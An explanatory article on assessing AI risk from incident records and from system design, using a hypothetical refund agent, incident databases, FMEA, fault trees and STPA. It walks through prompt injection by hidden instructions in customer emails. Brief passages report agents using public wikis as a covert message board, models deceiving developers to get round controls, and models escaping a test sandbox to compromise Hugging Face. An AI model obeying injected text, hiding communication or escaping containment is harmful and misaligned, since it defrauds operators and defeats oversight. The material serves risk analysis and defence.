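# Incident-Based and Design-Based Risk Assessment of AI Systems

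## What are incident-based and design-based risk assessment?

Assessing the risk of an AI system means estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. In an incident-based assessment, assessors judge the risk from records of harm or near misses involving the system or similar ones. In a design-based assessment, they judge it from the system's structure, its safeguards, and the people who will use it or might attack it. Medicine has long used both methods, under the names retrospective analysis and prospective hazard analysis.

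### A refund agent at three dates

Suppose an online retailer puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. The agent is a language model with access to the company's order database and payment system. It reads about 10,000 customer emails a month, checks each one against the order, and pays refunds of up to €200 on its own. An employee must approve larger refunds.

Before launch, the company has no incident record of its own, so an analyst who wants incidents must draw on cases from elsewhere. For example, customer-service chatbots have filled gaps in their knowledge with invented answers that sounded like company policy, and the companies have had to pay for it, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Courts to Companies* (2026). Such cases show that an invented refund policy is a real possibility and can end in court, but not how often to expect one per thousand emails, because news stories about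 bad answers seldom include the number of good ones. The cases also involve chatbots that only answer questions, which differ from an agent that moves money.

The analyst can learn more from the design at this stage. Anyone with an email account can send text to the model, which receives the customer's words and the company's instructions as one stream of text, so it might treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) supports this concern with a test in which text from an outsider could turn a digital bank's AI assistant into a channel for fraudulent messages. Vissers and Van hamme's firm sells protection against such attacks, but that does not invalidate the test result. The analyst also notices that the €200 limit applies to each refund and that nothing limits the number of refunds. She can therefore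 warn, before the first email arrives, that one unapproved refund costs at most €200 and that a hundred fraudulent emails could cost €20,000. She cannot tell from the design how many fraudsters will try.

After a month, the agent has handled 10,000 emails and issued four mistaken refunds, averaging €50, all because it misread an order. The average loss is two cents per email. Four events are too few for a reliable estimate, but studying the design could not have produced even a rough one. No fraud has been recorded, but one month without it is weak evidence that the risk is low. The design analyst can now check whether the safeguards work as planned. For example, the employee who approves large refunds may get forty a day and click through them without checking.

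By the end of the year, the agent has handled 120,000 emails and made 36 mistaken refunds, or 3 per 10,000 emails, at a total cost of €1,800. On one weekend in the ninth month, a fraudster also sent sixty emails with the same hidden instruction and collected sixty refunds of €150, or €9,000. The company now has a usable rate for ordinary mistakes, but it has seen only one fraud attack, which would be unsurprising whether the true average were one every three years or three a year. If the supplier replaced the underlying model after ten months, even the rate for ordinary mistakes is partly out of date, because the current agent handled only the last 20,000 emails. The design analyst had the attack on her list from the start, and a daily cap on refunds would have contained it, but she could not tell the company whether to expect it in the first week or the fifth year.

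### The basic terms

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it this way. So does the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The retailer's year shows why both likelihood and severity matter. There were 36 ordinary mistakes and only one attack, but the attack cost five times as much as all the mistakes together.

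A *hazard* is a condition or system behaviour that can lead to harm. The agent's readiness to obey text in a customer's email is a hazard from the first day, even if nobody exploits it. An *incident* is an event in which a system in use caused harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard worked. A *safeguard* is any part of the arrangement meant to prevent or limit harm, such as the €200 limit and the approving employee. If the employee stopped 24 wrongful refunds during the year, those are 24 near misses, and each is evidence of both the agent's error and the employee's alertness.

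*Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. The retailer measures it in emails, while an airline would measure it in flights and a hospital in patients. A count of incidents is hard to interpret without it. Thirty-six mistakes in 120,000 emails is a rate of 3 in 10,000, but the same 36 in 1,200 emails would be 3 in 100, which is too high to keep the agent running.

### Competing meanings of "incident"

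Harm actually caused is the plainest meaning of "incident", but the main sources of AI incident data and law do not share it.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mostly on press reports, has a wider definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), a paper by the database's editors, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Near misses and allegations therefore count, so an entry is not necessarily established fact. The database files reports of weaknesses that nobody has exploited separately as "issues", a category for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The paper's example is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system.

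The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. Perset and Aranda's paper defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. Hazards therefore include events that have happened as well as conditions in which nothing has happened yet. The paper also counts financial loss as harm to property, so a mistaken €50 refund qualifies as an incident.

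The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the word as an unplanned deviation in performance, and its examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime, which need not harm anyone. On that reading, an "incident" in EU law is closer to what an engineer would call a malfunction, and only a "serious incident" requires harm.

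Four events at the retailer come out differently under the three schemes:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €150 to a stranger who bought nothing | Incident, if someone alleges it | AI incident | Not a serious incident |
| The employee stops a wrongful €600 refund | Incident (near harm) | AI hazard | Not a serious incident |
| A tester shows that hidden text can trigger a refund; no one has exploited it | Issue | AI hazard | Not a serious incident |
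| The agent refuses refunds to customers whose names suggest a certain region | Incident, if someone alleges it | AI incident, if it breaches the customers' rights | Possibly a serious incident |

The last row differs from the first, though the sums are equally small, because the Commission's draft has different tests for fundamental rights and property. Its examples of reportable infringements of fundamental rights include a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, though the category is reserved for significant interference on a large scale. For property, the test is whether the damage leaves the thing unusable for its purpose, and the loss must exceed 5% of the purchase price. The drafters evidently had objects in mind, and the loss of €150 from a company's account falls far short of that test.

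If each wrongful payment counts once, the retailer had 120 incidents that year under the database's definition (96 payments and 24 near misses), 96 under the OECD's and no serious incidents under the EU's. All three counts describe the same behavior by the agent, so anyone who compares totals from two sources has to check the definitions before interpreting the difference.

Companies and other legislatures add further meanings of "incident". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main definitions and point out that a Californian law, SB 53, counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls as "critical safety incidents", even if no harm follows. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board.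 The company called this the "wiki incident". In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) found that it fitted none of the four harms in the EU definition. This is a trainer's reading of the text, not a regulator's ruling, but it is hard to fault. Later that month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which it discloses unexpected or concerning model behaviour. Because the criterion is behaviour, much of what these reports contain will be hazards and near misses.

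### Where testing before release fits

Developers test AI systems heavily before release. In an evaluation, they run the system on prepared tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make it misbehave. Both kinds of test produce counts of failures. These counts belong with design-based assessment rather than with incidents, because they measure how the system behaves under conditions the testers chose, and a failure in a test normally harms nobody. Sidhu and colleagues describe this work as testing against anticipated failure modes (particular ways in which a component or a step can go wrong) in controlled settings, and warn that real use may produce failures that no one anticipated.

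Suppose the retailer's testers write 2,000 emails with hidden instructions, in many different wordings, and the agent obeys 14 of them. This gives a 0.7% chance that the agent obeys such an email when one arrives. The rate of incidents also depends on how many arrive. If ten arrive in a month, the company should expect 0.07 wrongful refunds that month, which is less than one a year. If a thousand arrive, it should expect seven. Both estimates assume that fraudsters, like the testers, choose wordings without knowing which ones work. A fraudster who finds a wording that works will send it again, so sixty emails could lead to sixty wrongful refunds in a weekend.

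Testing and use can overlap. The EU AI Act has a category of "testing in real-world conditions", a temporary trial outside the laboratory that does not legally count as putting the system on the market. If the retailer tries the agent on 500 real customers, a wrongly refused refund is a real harm and the 500 emails are real exposure, so the trial yields incident evidence whatever its legal status. A test can also cause an incident by accident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage to Hugging Face goes into the incident record, but the models' scores on the evaluation do not.

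### How each method leans on the other

Counting incidents requires a judgment about their causes. If the weekend attack counts as sixty incidents, the retailer's rate for the year is 96 in 120,000, or 8 per 10,000. If it counts as one, the rate is 37 in 120,000, or about 3.1 per 10,000. McGregor and colleagues encountered this problem as generative models spread, and they introduced the term "variant" for an incident that shares its causative factors, kind of harm and the system involved with one already on file. An editor applying this definition has to decide what the causative factors were.

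Editors often cannot determine an incident's cause from the reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car. One car may brake for no reason on a highway and another may misread a stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish the two faults. One of the database's classification schemes therefore has annotators mark causes as known or potential. Near misses require even more inference, because someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. For example, the database has an entry on Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, which depends on the judgement that only the surrounding circumstances prevented harm.

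Editors also have to choose how to categorize incidents. They could put the attack on the retailer under "financial loss" if the scheme sorts by harm, or under "malicious instructions" if it sorts by cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same case differently, and they see some use in having several schemes side by side. A scheme can also become outdated. One that sorted systems by the techniques common before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents in an "other" category that grows every year and is of little use to an analyst looking for trends.

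Design-based assessment also borrows from incident-based assessment. A design analyst's list of possible failures comes only partly from the plans. The retailer's analyst wrote down "invents a refund policy" because other companies' chatbots had done it, and she based her guess at how often a busy employee will approve a bad refund on experience with busy employees. McGregor and colleagues hoped to encourage this borrowing by assembling large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which could come to define safety testing across the industry. That would make tests more realistic about known failures, but it would also make the two methods less independent than they appear. If the analyst takes her list from the same news stories that fill the database, a failure that no journalist noticed will be missing from both, and their agreement that it is not a problem will be very weak evidence.

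## What can an incident database tell us about risk?

An incident database turns scattered accounts of harm into records that an analyst can search, sort and count. The meaning of the counts depends on how cases enter the database, so it helps to follow one case.

### From a news story to a record

At her first visit to a urologist, an Australian patient agreed to the use of an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe invented a claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the claim went into her medical record. The broadcaster ABC reported the case in August 2026, and in September it became Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database.

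Anyone can send this database a link through a web form. An editor then decides whether the story describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. Coverage therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have. Incidents can also be added years after they were reported. One entry from September 2026, on a Kansas police lieutenant arrested for tracking his estranged wife with a license-plate reader, rests on a news story from October 2022. Counting incidents by entry date would place that case almost four years too late.

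The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in the news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains the method with a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to stop at an intersection and killed a 22-year-old. A classifier, a program trained on labeled examples, determines whether the sentence describes an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot. This method is much faster than editing by hand. In 2025 the monitor added about 330 incident reports a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The AI Incident Database assigned about 100 new incident numbers in the three months from August to October that year, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025).

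The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the two steps. The model first summarizes the incident, lists the harms and assigns the case to a category of risk. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in news stories had led to misclassifications. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now covers 13 kinds of harm, each with five severity levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

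The scribe's error would be hard to rate. The patient suffered distress, but a false drug history could also mislead the next doctor who reads it, and a scale that covers only harm that has already happened leaves out that possibility. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker's operators have since refined the software, and they say it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is respectable, but experts disagree too, so a chart of "severe" incidents over time depends on many judgment calls.

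Adding up several databases would count many events twice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed the duplicates from three of them: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, another catalogue compiled by hand. They first joined records that cited the same article. They then used a language model to discard OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Finally, they grouped records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and had the model sort each group into separate incidents. They told it to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. The total may therefore be somewhat too high.

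The merged set has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, and 6,129 of them come from the OECD's monitor alone. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) analyzed a copy of the AI Incident Database from July 27, 2026, which held 1,597 incidents. An undated page by Globaia gives higher totals for both sources. It lists over 14,000 entries for the OECD's monitor, evidently before any such cleaning, and over 5,000 for the AI Incident Database, which must be a count of news reports rather than incidents.

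### What the records establish

A single well-documented case proves that a harm is possible. After the urologist's appointment, no maker of AI scribes can treat an invented drug history as a theoretical concern. This holds however many similar errors went unreported, but it depends on the account being true, and the databases include allegations.

The records also show uses and victims that a designer might not think of. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who had reportedly used license-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The harm came from a user with legitimate access and fell on people who had never used the system. Allmendinger and colleagues' set includes an incident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to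 hospital. A designer listing the ways a warehouse robot could hurt people would probably start with collisions. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out that many risks of general-purpose models depend on context and may become apparent only after release. They propose catching these risks with reporting systems like those in healthcare and transportation.

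Repeated cases can reveal a pattern. One officer who stalks someone with a license-plate reader may be a rogue, but two such cases, in California and Kansas, suggest that police forces should look at who can search the system and who checks the searches. News stories are a poor guide to technical causes, but Richards and colleagues found them informative about what happens after a harm. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown makers led to the strongest demands for new laws.

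### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used more than 200 incidents from the same database to derive six mechanisms of harm.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that turn photos of real people into fake nudes |
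| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system meant for something else | Forum users made hateful recordings in cloned celebrity voices |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Users word their requests so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care for over 19% of the people in a program |
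| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge do not catch the error | Software flagged 97% of recorded English tests as suspicious, reviewers declared over half of those invalid, and the UK canceled visas |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where it is used | A gunshot detector kept Chicago police so busy that they answered emergency calls more slowly |

The system can work as its developer intended in cases of harm by design, misuse and integration harm, so a company that tests only for errors will overlook half of the mechanisms. Hoffmann checked the mechanisms by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common, with 89 cases. In 48 others, it was unclear from the reports whether someone had built a system for harm or misused an ordinary one.

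Hoffmann also concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, which matters for policy because many rules single out the most powerful models. However, Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation, and relied instead on the many examples of harm from single-purpose systems, such as the Arkansas algorithm and a program that gave Starbucks workers erratic shifts. These examples do refute the idea that only powerful models are dangerous, and a law limited to powerful models would not have helped the patients in Arkansas.

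An incident database cannot establish that capability makes little difference to risk. It includes only cases where something went wrong, so it does not show how often each kind of system works without harm. If simple systems caused 100 incidents in a billion uses and advanced models caused 50 in 100 million, simple systems would account for two thirds of the incidents, but the advanced models' incident rate would be five times as high (0.5 per million uses, compared with 0.1).

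News coverage distorts the picture further, and it is hard to tell in which direction. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing cases and topics of current debate, and suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. If so, a complete record would contain more harm from unglamorous systems, which would support the conclusion. But journalists also rarely learn of failures inside AI companies, where the most advanced models are used first. The mix of harms also varies with the source. Allmendinger and colleagues classify 43% of their merged set as malicious use and 13% as AI system safety and failures, although they classify some of what Hoffmann calls failure, such as biased output, under other categories.

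The sample is also from 2025, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which no shift-scheduling program could have done. Hoffmann's finding is best read as a description of the harms the press had reported by 2025, and it is poor evidence about what more capable models will do.

### Why reports can rise while the rate falls

Three quantities determine how many incidents a database receives:

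reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting fraction

The reporting fraction is the share of incidents that reach a database. Suppose a company's AI agents complete 10 million tasks in their first year and cause 20 incidents per million tasks, and the reporting fraction is 5%. In the second year, the company improves the agents, customers use them more, and journalists pay closer attention.

| | First year | Second year |
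|---|---|---|
| Exposure (tasks) | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reporting fraction | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Incident reports quadruple in a year, but a customer who gives the agent one task runs half the risk of a year earlier, and the public suffers twice as many incidents. Someone who sees only the reports would probably conclude that the agents had become four times as dangerous, which overstates both the customer's risk and the total number of incidents.

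The same uncertainty affects the real counts. The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025, when Richards and colleagues downloaded it, and about 1,200 in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By July 2026 it held 1,597. It therefore grew by about 33 incidents a month in the first period and 42 a month in the second, an increase of roughly a quarter. If the reporting fraction had stayed the same, the incident rate would have fallen by about 16% if AI use had risen by half between the two periods, and risen by about a quarter if use had not changed. Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, Sean McGregor, say that nobody can use raw counts to reliably tell such explanations apart.

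### Missing exposure data

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For deepfakes, it is unclear whether to count the files people generate, the people who see them or the occasions when one could do damage. In hiring, almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences.

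Incident rates for medical AI have at least three possible denominators: all outputs of an AI system, all decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and all patient encounters in which an AI system is active. The choice can greatly change the rate. In a hypothetical hospital, AI played a part in harm to 12 patients in a year. Its systems produced 1.2 million outputs, clinicians made 60,000 decisions with AI advice, and AI was active in 20,000 encounters. The rate is 1 per 100,000 outputs, 20 per 100,000 decisions, or 60 per 100,000 encounters. All three rates are correct, so a supplier can report the lowest one without stating anything false.

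Better records could solve part of this problem. Santoro notes that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions directly if their electronic records flagged them, but most do not. The resulting rate still wouldn't show whether AI had made care worse. Doctors also write false statements in medical records, so to judge the scribe fairly, we need to compare its error rate with that of notes written without it.

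### How much goes unreported

To measure a reporting fraction, researchers need a second, more complete record to compare with the first. Such a record exists for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. The average delay between an event and its report in the database was 170 days, and more than half the months had no incident. They tried to correct for delay, exposure and media attention with statistical models, but judged the models inadequate for determining risk on their own.

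Incidents can escape notice even inside the company that runs the system. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident log from June 2020 to February 2024. Automated monitors missed 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, which engineers, customers and other people reported instead, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The researchers point out that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users were often the ones who noticed bad answers from a model.

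The 38.3% figure means that a company relying on its monitors alone would have missed more than a third of the incidents it logged. An "incident" here is a fault in the service, such as slow responses or a failed deployment, and need not harm anyone. The log excludes faults that neither a monitor nor a person noticed, so the figure does not measure how many faults went unrecorded.

Companies disclose very little of this knowledge to the public. Chincholikar and Chawla took 307 incidents involving US-listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, for the 12 months after the incident. They could identify only four incidents (1.3%) in the filings. For another three, the company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. The disclosed cases tended to be expensive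 or to have legal consequences. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. In a larger, overlapping set, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves.

Neither study shows that the companies broke the law. US securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single wrong answer from a chatbot seldom matters to Alphabet's value. The 1.3% is therefore the reporting fraction of one channel that was never meant to record incidents, and it applies only to incidents that the press had already found. Still, it shows that an analyst cannot use company filings to fill gaps in press coverage.

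Liability gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a detailed and honest account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but they avoid calling them incidents. Near misses are even less likely to become public. Aviation has collected them for decades, but AI has no widely used system for this, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

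### Harms that are hard to count

Some harms never take the form of an event. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy use and the effects of overreliance on education and of AI companions on human relationships. The MIT AI Incident Tracker likewise leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. The formula can't be applied to these harms because there is no incident to multiply. An assessor can infer almost nothing from a small number of education entries about whether students are learning less.

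In other cases, the event is clear but its cause is disputed. The AI Incident Database includes an October 2024 attack in Zürich in which a student stabbed three five-year-old boys. According to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. News reports cannot establish whether it would have happened without ChatGPT, and Paeth and colleagues observe that even investigators with full access may be unable to answer such questions. An estimate of the harm AI causes will be too high if it includes every case of this kind and too low if it includes only those with proof.

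Databases also generally give a single entry to a fault repeated across many users, so the number of entries doesn't show how many people were harmed. The scribe's error, which affected one patient, has one number in the AI Incident Database. So does the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government after the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. If the editors had given each family its own entry, that scandal would have swamped the rest of the database.

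Underreporting can make an incident rate estimated from a database much too low. Suppose an AI scribe invents a serious claim in one appointment out of 2,000, and doctors use it in four million appointments a year. Each year, 2,000 patients will have false records. A newspaper may run a story about the first patient to complain and none about the others, because similar cases are no longer news. The database then has one entry for 2,000 incidents, a reporting fraction of 0.05%.

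### Using the records for what they can support

Better exposure data would help most, and some substitutes already exist. Abraham and colleagues used miles driven for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, they had to rely on the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. Bookmarking a program is weak evidence of using it to make a fraudulent video, and the researchers call their results indicative.

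They therefore propose giving up on exact rates for now. Public health agencies classify an epidemic as emerging, accelerating or declining even when their case counts are poor, and a panel of experts could do the same for a type of AI incident. The proposed scale has six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". This would be more useful to a regulator than a raw count, but it still depends on the missing denominator. The researchers define rapid expansion as incidents increasing faster than the use of the system, so experts without data on use have to guess whether a harm is in that phase.

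Guesses published by an incident database may also reach a wider audience than intended. The AI Incident Database's blog once described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* cited a "study" in reporting that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

Many uses of an incident database don't require a rate. A hospital choosing an AI scribe can search the records for the kinds of error to test for, and a police force can learn from the stalking cases to audit searches of its license-plate readers. Where exposure is known, even an incomplete record gives a minimum rate, provided the reports are true. In the first year of the example above, ten reports in 10 million tasks show a rate of at least one per million. That would be enough to refute a supplier's assurance of no more than one incident per ten million tasks, but not an assurance of no more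 than one per 100,000, which would also be false because the true rate was two per 100,000.

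## How is risk worked out from a system's design?

A design analyst starts from a description of the system and works out how it could cause harm. Engineers have several techniques for this. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) examines a process step by step, and a fault tree covers failures that do harm in combination. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) also covers harm when every part works, and a threat model covers people who want the system to go wrong. The retailer's analyst can apply all four to the refund agent before launch.

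### FMEA: one step at a time

Hospitals adopted FMEA in the early 1990s from industries such as aerospace and car making. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe the procedure in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team from several professions draws a process as a flowchart and lists the ways each step could go wrong, with their causes and effects. The team then gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) and deals first with the failure modes that have the highest RPNs.

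The analyst sits down with a customer-service worker and an accountant, and their list includes these four entries:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | The agent picks the wrong order | The customer has several | A refund of the wrong amount | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Read the email | The agent obeys hidden instructions | The email and the company's instructions reach the model as one text | Payments to a fraudster | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
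| Approve a large refund | The employee clicks through | Forty requests a day | A wrongful refund of over €200 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
| Pay | The payment goes out twice | The payment system is slow and the agent tries again | The customer gets double | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The double payment is the kind of problem FMEA typically finds. Someone worried about fraud would probably not think of it, but a team that goes through every step has to consider what happens when the payment system is slow. It is also easy to fix, because if every refund has its own reference number, the payment system can reject a repeat.

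The scores are less helpful, because the wrong order (3×8×8) and the hidden instructions (8×3×8) both score 192, although a wrong order occasionally costs the company €50 and hidden instructions could cost it thousands in a weekend.

The tie comes from multiplying ranks, which show only that one thing is worse than another and not by how much. On the probability scale that Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams used, 5 stood for one occurrence every six months, 8 for one a month, and 9 for one every three to four days. A failure that moves from 8 to 9 happens about nine times as often, but its RPN rises by only an eighth. An extra point of severity also raises some RPNs more than others. It adds 64 to the RPN of the wrong order (4×8×8 = 256) but only 24 to that of the hidden instructions (9×3×8 = 216), so a one-point disagreement about the severity of a minor failure can move it further up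 the list than the same disagreement about a serious one. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the highest below 1,000 is 900, so the size of the gap between two RPNs means very little.

The analyst would do better to estimate how often each problem will occur and how much it will cost in euros. If she expects 30 wrong orders a year at €50 each, and one successful attack every two years at €10,000, the expected annual losses are €1,500 from wrong orders and €5,000 from attacks. Both frequencies are guesses, but her colleagues can see what they mean and dispute them. The most useful product of an FMEA is its list of possible failures, though researchers who compared hospital teams' lists with incident reports found that the list can have gaps.

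### Fault trees: failures in combination

In an FMEA, analysts consider each failure separately, but some harms require several failures at once. For these, an analyst can draw a fault tree, which starts from the harmful event and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at a US nuclear power plant. That study also used event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow the success or failure of each safeguard to the possible outcomes.

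Suppose the retailer adds a fraud filter, a program that checks every refund above €200 before the employee sees it. The fault tree for a large wrongful refund then looks like this:

- **The company pays a wrongful refund of more than €200** (AND: all three must happen)
  - The agent proposes the refund (OR: any one is enough)
    - It misreads the order
    - It obeys hidden instructions
    - It invents a refund policy
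  - The filter lets the refund through
  - The employee approves it

At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, she calculates the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from one. For example, two independent causes with probabilities of 2% and 1% give 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%, just under their sum of 3%.

Suppose the filter and the employee each miss 1% of wrongful refunds. If their failures are independent, both miss the same refund in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in 10,000. But the retailer has built the system so that both of them read the agent's summary of the case and not the customer's email. A convincing but false summary can fool both, which makes it a common cause. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from such summaries, the calculation changes:

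| | Calculation | Per 10,000 wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail because of the same summary | 0.1 × 0.01 | 10 |
| Both fail for separate reasons | 0.009 × 0.009 | 0.8 |
| Total | | about 11 |

The pair's chance of failing is eleven times the figure from the simple multiplication, even though nine tenths of each one's failures are independent. A third checker who read the same summary would hardly help, because the ten shared failures would remain. Showing the employee the original email could remove most of the shared failures with almost no extra effort.

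Jackson and colleagues report that most models of AI risk assume their uncertain quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. One reason for assuming independence is the amount of work needed to account for links between quantities. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten quantities has 45.

The tree also shows a weakness that was not obvious from the FMEA table. Two safeguards must fail before the agent can issue a large wrongful refund, but there is no AND gate for refunds below €200, so a single email that the agent obeys is enough to cause one.

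### STPA: harm without a failure

A customer returns three items that cost €190 each. The agent refunds each item separately, and because each refund is below the limit, the employee never sees that €570 has gone out. If the claim was false, the company has lost €570 even though the agent, the payment system and the limit all worked as designed. An analyst who looks only for failures may not notice the problem.

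STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Harm occurs when a person or a program gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, or omits one that was needed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the four stages:

1. List the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
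3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command. These explanations are called loss scenarios.

For the refund agent, the losses are money paid out wrongly and refunds that customers never get. In the control structure, a manager sets the rules, the agent commands the payment system, and the employee approves large refunds and can suspend the agent. The manager and employee get little feedback, since the employee sees only requests above €200 and the manager gets only a monthly total.

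At the third stage, the analyst considers four ways in which each command can be unsafe. For the employee's power to suspend the agent, they are:

| The command | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The employee does not suspend the agent | Fraudulent emails are arriving |
| The employee suspends the agent | Nothing is wrong, and customers wait for their money |
| The employee suspends it too late | The attack starts on Friday evening, and the employee comes back on Monday |
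| The suspension lasts too long | The company has fixed the fault, but the agent stays off |

In a loss scenario for the late suspension, each fraudulent refund is within the limit, so no alert goes out, and the colleague on weekend duty has no authority to switch the agent off. The remedies are a daily cap, an alert based on the total paid out, and a weekend contact who can stop the agent. The retailer in the example had none of these in place and lost €9,000 in the ninth month.

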